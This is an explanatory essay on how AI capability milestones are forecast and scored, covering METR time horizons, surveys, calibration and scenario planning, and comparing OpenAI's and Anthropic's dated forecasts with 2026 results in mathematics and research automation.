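# Forecasting AI milestones: which capabilities can be expected with confidence, and which have uncertain dates

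## What does it mean to be confident about an AI milestone?

AI forecasting estimates when AI systems will first be able to do particular things, such as building a website without help, proving a new theorem or folding laundry. AI companies, professional forecasters, government planners and academics who survey researchers all make such estimates. Firms and ministries use them to decide when to retrain staff, change a law or build a defence. Many forecasters divide the capabilities they expect into those they are confident about and those they cannot date. This division is less useful when the meaning of "confident" is unclear, and in practice forecasters use the word for at least four different claims.

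A *milestone* is a stated capability that an AI system either has or lacks at a given date. Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, is a milestone, but "getting good at mathematics" is not, because nobody could say which day it happened. A forecast therefore needs a *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether the event has happened, and a small change in the rule changes the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a stricter test, that someone had "achieved and made public" the result. If one of those laboratories could build a laundry-folding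 robot within a year but chose not to, the task would count as achieved only under the feasibility rule.

### How people measure progress

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, maintains a benchmark of mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026).

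The *time horizon* converts scores of this kind into a more familiar unit, the time a task takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that gives the chance of success for any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it is 80%.

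The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, a slope chosen here for easy arithmetic, the odds are even on a two-hour task, 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success, on a thirty-minute task. The system's 80% horizon is therefore thirty minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

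*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The chance of success also differs from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of a colleague who knows the project.

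The figure also covers only software and research work. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that one leading model's horizon for making real coffee is about two minutes. Error bars have been roughly a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of two hours might be one hour or four. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that hard. The suite is close to *saturation*, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between systems.

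*Doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that it had been doubling faster since 2024. They measured a horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At a seven-month doubling time, the leading horizon would reach 220 minutes seven months later and 440 after fourteen. But the rate may not hold long enough to predict a date.

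Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so none of them gives a long record of progress. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one score per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch uses the overlapping scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, explains that the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 140 is halfway between them in estimated ability. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage differences between scores are not meaningful, and a score alone does not show which tasks a model can do.

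### Four claims in one word

A forecaster who is confident about AI that can wire a new house may mean only that such a system will exist someday. Her claim sets no deadline, so the passage of time can't prove it wrong, but it is also of little use to anyone planning a budget. It does rule out the view that machines will never be able to do the task.

A forecaster who is confident about a milestone may mean that the system will exist by a given date, a claim that can be checked when the date comes. In Grace and colleagues' late-2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do household wiring within 17 years, by around 2040. They gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028. A 50% date, or *median date*, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Readers can easily mistake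 it for a prediction that the milestone will arrive then, but it expresses no confidence in that date.

A forecaster may also be confident about the order in which milestones will arrive. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of imagined futures for policymakers, large-scale automation of physical labour lags behind that of cognitive work even in a future where AI progress takes off, for reasons such as liability and cost. A forecaster can accept that order without having a view on whether office work will be automated in 2028 or in 2045. Sometimes logic alone determines the order. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, cannot arrive before machines that fold laundry well, because folding laundry is one of those tasks.

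Last, she may be describing how strong her evidence is. Two people can both say 70%, one after years of measurements and the other after a moment's thought. A fair test is how far a year's news would move the number. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the last two surveys, so some movement was reasonable, but a forecast that moved by one year over six years and then by thirteen years in a single year had little evidence behind it. A narrow error band doesn't show that the evidence is strong. The band around the 2023 average was narrower than the year before because the sample was larger, and respondents' answers were no closer together.

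### A forecast is a curve

A full forecast of when a milestone will arrive is a curve, F(t), which gives the probability that it has arrived by time t. The curve never falls as t grows, and it may level off below 100% if the milestone might never arrive. Confidence that the milestone will eventually arrive is the height the curve finally reaches, and confidence that it will arrive by a particular year is the curve's height in that year. The order of two milestones is harder to see from their curves. The curves can be wide and overlap even when the milestones are sure to arrive in sequence, if whatever delays one also delays the other. The curve also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is.

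Surveys use two kinds of question to find points on the curve. For a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the probability of reaching the milestone within a given time, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. For a fixed-probability question, they estimate when that probability will reach a given level, such as 10%, 50% or 90%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, treats both as ways of finding points on the same curve, and a respondent with one settled curve would give matching answers. Real respondents' answers differ by question type. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away under fixed years and 17 under fixed probabilities. Nobody has shown which form is more accurate.

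Grace and colleagues collected three points from each person, fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them, and averaged the curves. Gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually, so the fit assumes that every milestone will be reached. A respondent who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a milestone will never be reached has no way to express that doubt.

Suppose two milestones, Narrow and Wide, each have a median date of 2030. An 80% interval runs from the year the curve reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%, which is 2029 to 2031 for Narrow and 2027 to 2050 for Wide. Straight lines between Wide's three known points give rough values for the years in between.

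| Probability of arrival by | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | under 10% | 23% |
| 2029 | 10% | 37% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| 2032 | over 90% | 54% |
| 2040 | over 90% | 70% |

A curve that climbs quickly and then flattens would put Wide nearer 60% by 2032, which changes little. For example, if the milestone is AI interpretation good enough for a courtroom, an official may have to decide today whether to train court interpreters who will qualify in 2032. If the forecast looks like Narrow, she can assume the technology will be ready, with less than a one in ten chance of being wrong. If it looks like Wide, cancelling the course leaves a nearly one in two chance that the courts will have neither AI nor human interpreters, and running it unchanged will more likely than not produce graduates who can't find interpreting work. She would do better to run a smaller class, or a course that also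 leads to other work, and to set a date to review the decision.

So for 2032 Narrow counts as high-probability and Wide as uncertain, even though a headline would give both as "2030". These labels apply only to 2032. By 2029 Wide is more than three times as likely as Narrow to have arrived, so an official would be wrong to take "uncertain" to mean "not soon". It also matters which interval a forecaster quotes. Grace and colleagues plot the 25% to 75% range, which holds only half the probability and so looks tighter than an 80% interval drawn from the same beliefs.

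### Checking a forecaster

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

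Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the milestone arrives by then and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

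A score of 0.49 does not show that the 70% forecast was wrong, because that forecast allowed a 30% chance of failure. A rival who said 40% gave failure a 60% chance, so the miss favours the rival's forecast by only two to one, which is weak evidence. Ten forecasts are still too few to judge by, since a well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. If only fifty of a hundred such forecasts came true, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

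AI milestones are rarely independent. One burst of progress in the underlying models can bring a dozen of them forward together, so a dozen correct forecasts may reflect a single lucky guess. A claim that something will arrive some day, with no date attached, can never be scored.

### What is already on its way

Oil industry planners used a similar division half a century ago. Pierre Wack headed the Royal Dutch/Shell group that studied the company's business environment through the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) used the term *predetermined elements* for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, an observer knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. The outcomes that remain open are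 the *critical uncertainties*. According to *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008), the scenario method includes predetermined elements in every imagined future, and the futures differ in how the most important uncertainties turn out.

Wack's main case is an example of being confident that an event will happen without knowing when. By 1973 his team at Shell was sure that oil prices would jump, but did not know how soon or how far. Their 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. They also worked out how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come for five or fifteen years. Wack was describing his own team's success more than a decade later, so the case illustrates the method but is weak evidence that it works.

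The Government Office for Science has applied the method to AI. It lists six critical uncertainties, including how rapidly AI will improve, and its five scenarios for 2030 range from systems that outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks to systems that outperform experts at virtually all of them. One theme that recurs across most or all of the scenarios is that capabilities will continue to increase. This expresses confidence in the direction of change but not in any particular task, and the office assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so an official cannot use them to determine which milestones to expect by 2030.

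Art Kleiner, who teaches scenario work at New York University, uses Wack's term in an essay that the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpted in June 2026. He presents as one known fact that efforts to manage AI must happen "practically overnight". This is a judgement about urgency, and a weaker basis for a forecast than a flood upstream. The Ganges forecast works because the rain has already fallen and people know how fast the river runs. The data centres that companies are already building are partly comparable to that rain, but nobody has a similar timetable for getting from a larger data centre to a robot that can wire a house.

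## Which capabilities have AI developers said they are sure of, and how did those forecasts turn out?

The companies that train the leading AI systems see each new one before the public does, so they might predict dates more accurately than outsiders. Two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have published dated forecasts that readers can now compare with events. The companies seldom give probabilities. They write that they "expect" something, that they are "pretty confident" of it or that it "could" happen, and readers have to judge how much confidence each phrase expresses.

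### OpenAI's forecast of discoveries

OpenAI made two forecasts about science in its policy statement *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025. It expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries", and it was "pretty confident" that in "2028 and beyond" it would have systems that could make "more significant discoveries". It added that it could be wrong, but that this was what its research progress appeared to indicate.

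OpenAI's phrase for the harder achievement, "pretty confident", sounds at least as sure as "expect", its word for the easier one. This is consistent, because the harder achievement has two more years to arrive. The weakness of both forecasts is that they have no resolution criterion. OpenAI did not explain how large a discovery must be to count as significant, or in which science. It wrote in the same statement that AI can discover new knowledge either autonomously or by making people more effective, so a result that a person and an AI system reach together should count.

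The date is also loose. "2028 and beyond" has no end year, so taken literally, the forecast could never fail. Most readers would take it to mean that significant discoveries would begin in about 2028, in which case OpenAI would be wrong if they began much earlier or much later.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics supplied the clearest tests, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions in the code, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

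On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first "somewhat famous" problem that a language model had resolved (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In August Anthropic reported a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function, which Claude found while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and a Lean version passed the standard validation tool. OpenAI had forecast "very small discoveries" for 2026, and either result is enough for that forecast to have come true months before the end of the year.

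The larger claims began on 8 September, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether the velocity of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's proof shows that the velocity can become infinite. It describes a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite, as Mint explains in *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. About 10,000 AI agents, running in parallel on an unreleased OpenAI model, reached the proof in 88 hours. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

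Mathematicians have good reason to believe the result, but institutions have been slower to accept it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence, but still added "if the result holds up". Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society wrote in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the problem "may finally have been resolved". On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that someone had settled it. By then, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger solution of their own.

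Rivalry influenced when this milestone was reached. OpenAI says it ran its best model on the Millennium problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to the Hindustan Times in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on the related Euler equations, the International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. A forecaster who knew exactly what the model could do could still have missed the date, because it also depended on when somebody decided to spend the money.

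On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so it published on about one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, uses for hard questions. The most admired result, which Roberts describes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, is a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who proved it would win "an instant Fields Medal".

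The quality of the whole collection is much less certain than that of its best result. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that OpenAI itself found in the first day.

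*OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (Fakti.bg) reports that an OpenAI representative acknowledged that about half of the results were released without full verification. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Nobody outside the company yet knows how many of the 722 papers are both correct and interesting.

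### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper.

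The Lean and Mathlib communities checked it within a day. In their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof and explained why:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
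- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The proof could be wrong only if all of those checkers had unnoticed bugs that happened to let the same false step through. None of the year's other mathematical claims has had as thorough a public check.

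The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge says his argument also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family. A formal check also doesn't explain the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understands it, as the International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The AI newsletter thezvi reported that by late November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand.

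The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require that the proof has been published for at least two years and that mathematicians generally accept it, according to the International Business Times article *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute therefore could not pay before late 2028, even if the proof is sound.

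Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then often "outpaced" him and made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The result is evidence of what a specialist and an AI system can do together, and weaker evidence of what the system would have done alone. People may also have been able to get the result on their own. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance.

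OpenAI's second forecast was thus too cautious by about two years, at least for mathematics. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a significant discovery by any ordinary standard, and OpenAI did not require discoveries across the sciences. "More significant discoveries" could be read that broadly, since OpenAI also looked forward to faster progress in materials science, drug development and climate modelling in the same statement, and success in mathematics does not show progress in those fields.

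Forecasters outside the AI companies did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts outside their own specialty, whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. They gave it a 10% chance, according to Understanding AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

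### OpenAI's two research targets

OpenAI's other dated claims are goals. In autumn 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said these were internal goals that the company plans around, and that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about" the dates. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, quotes this remark in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found it unclear how far OpenAI was predicting and how far it was stating an ambition.

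Dates that are goals should be scored differently from forecasts. A company can sensibly set a goal it thinks it has a one in three chance of reaching, so missing it would not show poor judgement. Reaching a goal also earns less credit than a correct forecast would, because the company can move staff and computing power towards it.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built its intern, which it defines as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had reached this goal "according to its own metrics".

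OpenAI published figures to support the claim. By mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one in June. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Measured success rates generally rose between January and July.

However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful runs on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also rarely left high-level planning to the agents.

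These figures fit the definition, which requires only work under human direction, but establish little else. Agent-workdays measure effort, so Kahn's article is wrong to open by calling them "research output". An agent that spends three days on a useless experiment adds three days to the total. "Can carry out" is also a generous description if tasks of less than a working day usually need a person to intervene, because tasks of several days probably need more intervention. OpenAI chose the goal, worded the definition and did the measuring. An outsider can conclude that its agents do a great deal of research work, but not that they crossed a particular threshold in September rather than in June or the following January.

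The 2028 target is harder to judge. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. "Less" is a matter of degree, so two observers in March 2028 could disagree about whether the same system meets the target. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress".

Whether it arrives on time will also depend on what OpenAI permits. Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns across the industry, and that he expected confidence in monitoring AI systems to increasingly limit progress. The effect of such restraint on the date is hard to estimate. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the share of its chips going to them fell by about 59% in a week, and most of that computing power moved to other models.

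### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it wrote in recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. Redwood wrote in late 2025 that it knew of no other AI company with an official timeline of this kind.

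The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Such a system can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

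The company has expressed varying degrees of confidence. Redwood Research collected the different wordings and tentatively suggested what probability each might imply.

| Where it appeared | Wording | Redwood's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026" | a substantial chance, perhaps above 25% |
| Submission to the White House office | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | a substantial chance, perhaps above 25% |
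| Anthropic's post about the submission | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | above 50% |
| Submission to the White House office | "will be built during this Administration" | perhaps 80% by January 2029 |

The post cites Amodei's essay for "we expect", but Amodei wrote only "could" and added that powerful AI might take much longer. A policymaker who read only the post would infer a probability about twice as high as the essay supports. Redwood chose a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 as a fair reading.

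It also turned the definition into something that people could check. Powerful AI, on its reading, would be able to do three things:

- carry AI research forward with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of a company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood would count the forecast as false if AI systems clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027. It gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because that would require much faster progress than existing trends, including the trend in METR's time horizon. It also expected many less common skills that are hard to automate to delay full automation after AI systems had mastered most engineering work.

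Redwood conceded that the trends it relied on might be misleading, because AI systems had been doing serious software engineering for only about a year and a half. Someone who had watched them go from useless to decent in that time could reasonably expect another such jump. But Redwood still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI took over all the engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026.

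A failure in 2027 would not by itself discredit Anthropic. If the company meant 50%, it thought a miss was as likely as a success. A miss would then favour Redwood's 6% forecast by less than two to one (0.94 to 0.50), while a success would favour Anthropic's by more than eight to one (0.50 to 0.06). Although most people would call Anthropic's forecast more daring, Redwood took the bigger risk with its reputation.

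In early December 2026 the forecast is still open, and AI seems much closer to meeting some parts of the definition than others. Amodei's essay gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI can do, and AI has now done this. The essay also mentions writing extremely good novels, but whether AI can do that is in dispute. In late November thezvi still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing, but the same post quotes Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, calling Google's new Gemini Neon model "great at writing".

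AI research is the most important test. Redwood described what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By September, AI systems would have to complete most of the engineering tasks that take a human engineer many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks. OpenAI's figures for the summer are far short of that, since people stepped in on most tasks of a few hours.

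These figures come from a rival company and count interventions rather than failures, so the comparison is rough. They are still closer to Redwood's own forecast for the end of 2026, which was that AI would succeed on tasks of nearly a day and engineers would work about 1.75 times as fast. METR's time horizon can no longer settle the question, because METR stops trusting its measurements at about 16 hours, which is where Redwood's extrapolation put the leading systems by the end of 2026.

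### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei also made a forecast with a much nearer date. He said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He was less definite about the next step, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

Redwood Research concluded in late 2025 that the 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation "somewhat complicated". Amodei did not specify whether he meant code at Anthropic, at AI companies or in the world at large, and the forecast might have been nearly right for Anthropic but could be badly wrong for the world. The result also depends on which kinds of code are counted. Redwood thought that AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed to the company's codebase,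 and a larger share of things like single-use scripts.

The share of code written by AI can depend heavily on which code is counted. Suppose an engineer commits 1,000 lines in a week, 600 of them written by AI, and also runs 3,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all written by AI. AI has then written 60% of the committed code but 90% of all the code, so Amodei's supporters and critics could cite different figures and both be accurate.

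Redwood's more basic objection was that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much useful work AI adds. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40% while it was writing much of their code. An AI system can write 90% of the code while people spend their time deciding what to build and finding out why it doesn't work. So even if the forecast had clearly come true, it would have been weak evidence that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027.

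### Amodei's distinction between tasks

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei sorted capabilities differently, by whether anyone can check the results. He was nearly certain about *verifiable tasks*, whose results people or programs can check easily and reliably, such as code with tests or a formal proof, and less sure about tasks that are hard to check.

This division is more useful than a single date for powerful AI, because a reader can accept one part of the forecast and doubt the rest. Events in the following months fit it well. The Riemann proof is about as verifiable as intellectual work can be, and it arrived decades earlier than Tao had guessed. Understanding AI raised the possibility that such ability "doesn't generalize very far" beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, leaving systems that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics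 but struggle to plan a wedding.

However, the forecasts match the results partly because some kinds of progress are easier to see. Everybody can see within a day when AI does well on a verifiable task, but observers argue about whether it has done well at planning or judgement, so progress there will look slower than it is. This also makes it hard to test Amodei's doubts about tasks that are hard to check.

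### Incentives and inside knowledge

Developers gain from bold forecasts because a company that seems close to powerful AI can more easily raise money, hire researchers and get governments' attention. The Hindustan Times describes how OpenAI and Anthropic turned mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing" for their best models. Alpöge announced his proof in the week that Anthropic floated on the stock market, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

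The errors run in both directions, however, so incentives don't simply inflate forecasts. Amodei's date for code was too early, at least on Redwood's reading, while OpenAI's date for significant discoveries was about two years too late. Companies can also gain from modest forecasts. In the statement that predicted "very small discoveries", OpenAI argued that most developers should face minimal additional regulation, and it predicted that daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant". A forecast that AI would resolve the Riemann hypothesis within a year would have been hard to reconcile with that argument. There is no evidence that OpenAI adjusted its forecast for this reason, but companies can have reasons to make their forecasts either too early or too late, so it is hard to correct for their incentives by moving every date later.

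The main reason to listen to developers' forecasts is that developers know things outsiders don't. OpenAI's mathematical results, for example, came from models that nobody outside the company could test, so an outsider in August 2026 had little chance of knowing they were coming. This advantage should be greatest when developers forecast their own work a few months ahead. Amodei, who heads a company that makes coding systems, made such a forecast about code for the next three to six months, and it still appears to have been wrong. A year ahead, OpenAI's scientists did not foresee how much progress there would be in mathematics, despite having full access to their own research. Four or five forecasts from two companies are too few to judge calibration, but they give no sign that inside knowledge has made the dates accurate.

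A company's forecast may also reflect the views of fewer people than it seems to. Redwood knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though it thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

The incentives matter least where outsiders can check the claim. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers on Anthropic's claim about the Riemann hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code in a day. OpenAI's claim about its research intern is harder to check because the evidence consists of the company's own counts of its agents. Intermediate predictions could make forecasts easier to check too. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asked for intermediate ones that would show well before 2027 whether the company was on course. As of late 2025, Redwood knew of none apart from the forecasts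 about code.

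## How do independent commentators sort the capabilities they expect?

Several people outside the AI companies publish the kind of short-range, checkable lists that Redwood wanted from Anthropic. Some of them expect AI to overtake people at most intellectual work within a few years, and others think the field is badly overhyped. They also sort capabilities by different rules. One forecaster gives the odds that AI will do a task by a certain date, another often gives only the earliest year it could happen, and a third labels predictions "high confidence" or "low confidence". A reader needs to know a forecaster's rule to interpret their score, because some rules make it much easier to be right.

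### Odds for a single year

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and was fairly sure AI could not yet do any of the ten. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being possible by 31 December and each harder one about 20%, so she expected roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to become possible. She graded all ten forecasts on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the same blog.

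| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | August status | Harder task (about 20%) | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
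| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as an admired classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

With four and a half months of the year left, AI had done about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, close to what she had expected for the whole year. She felt that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

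In August, it was unclear whether AI could write a mathematics paper by itself, because several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough. OpenAI's release of AI-written manuscripts in October has largely resolved those doubts. If OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is correct, few journals would reject it. Cotra had thought AI would probably remain unable to write such a paper all year.

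The children's party is more puzzling, because Cotra thought that AI already had every component skill but could find nobody who had seen it organise a party from start to finish. She suspected that it might be possible only with more preparation and expense than a party is worth. She was confident that AI could not yet plan a wedding, because plenty of people would pay for an AI wedding planner and she thought she would have heard of the first success. She also expected poor reliability and judgement to hurt agents badly on a project of that size.

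A weakness of Cotra's grading is that she relied heavily on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer was that an AI system had probably already organised a party without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer was that this was doubtful, and Cotra sided with Sol. Fable initially graded the video test as passed, but when Cotra asked the models for their best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Cotra also pointed out a bias in her choice of tasks, which were easy to specify. Such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so her results probably overstate progress on vaguer work.

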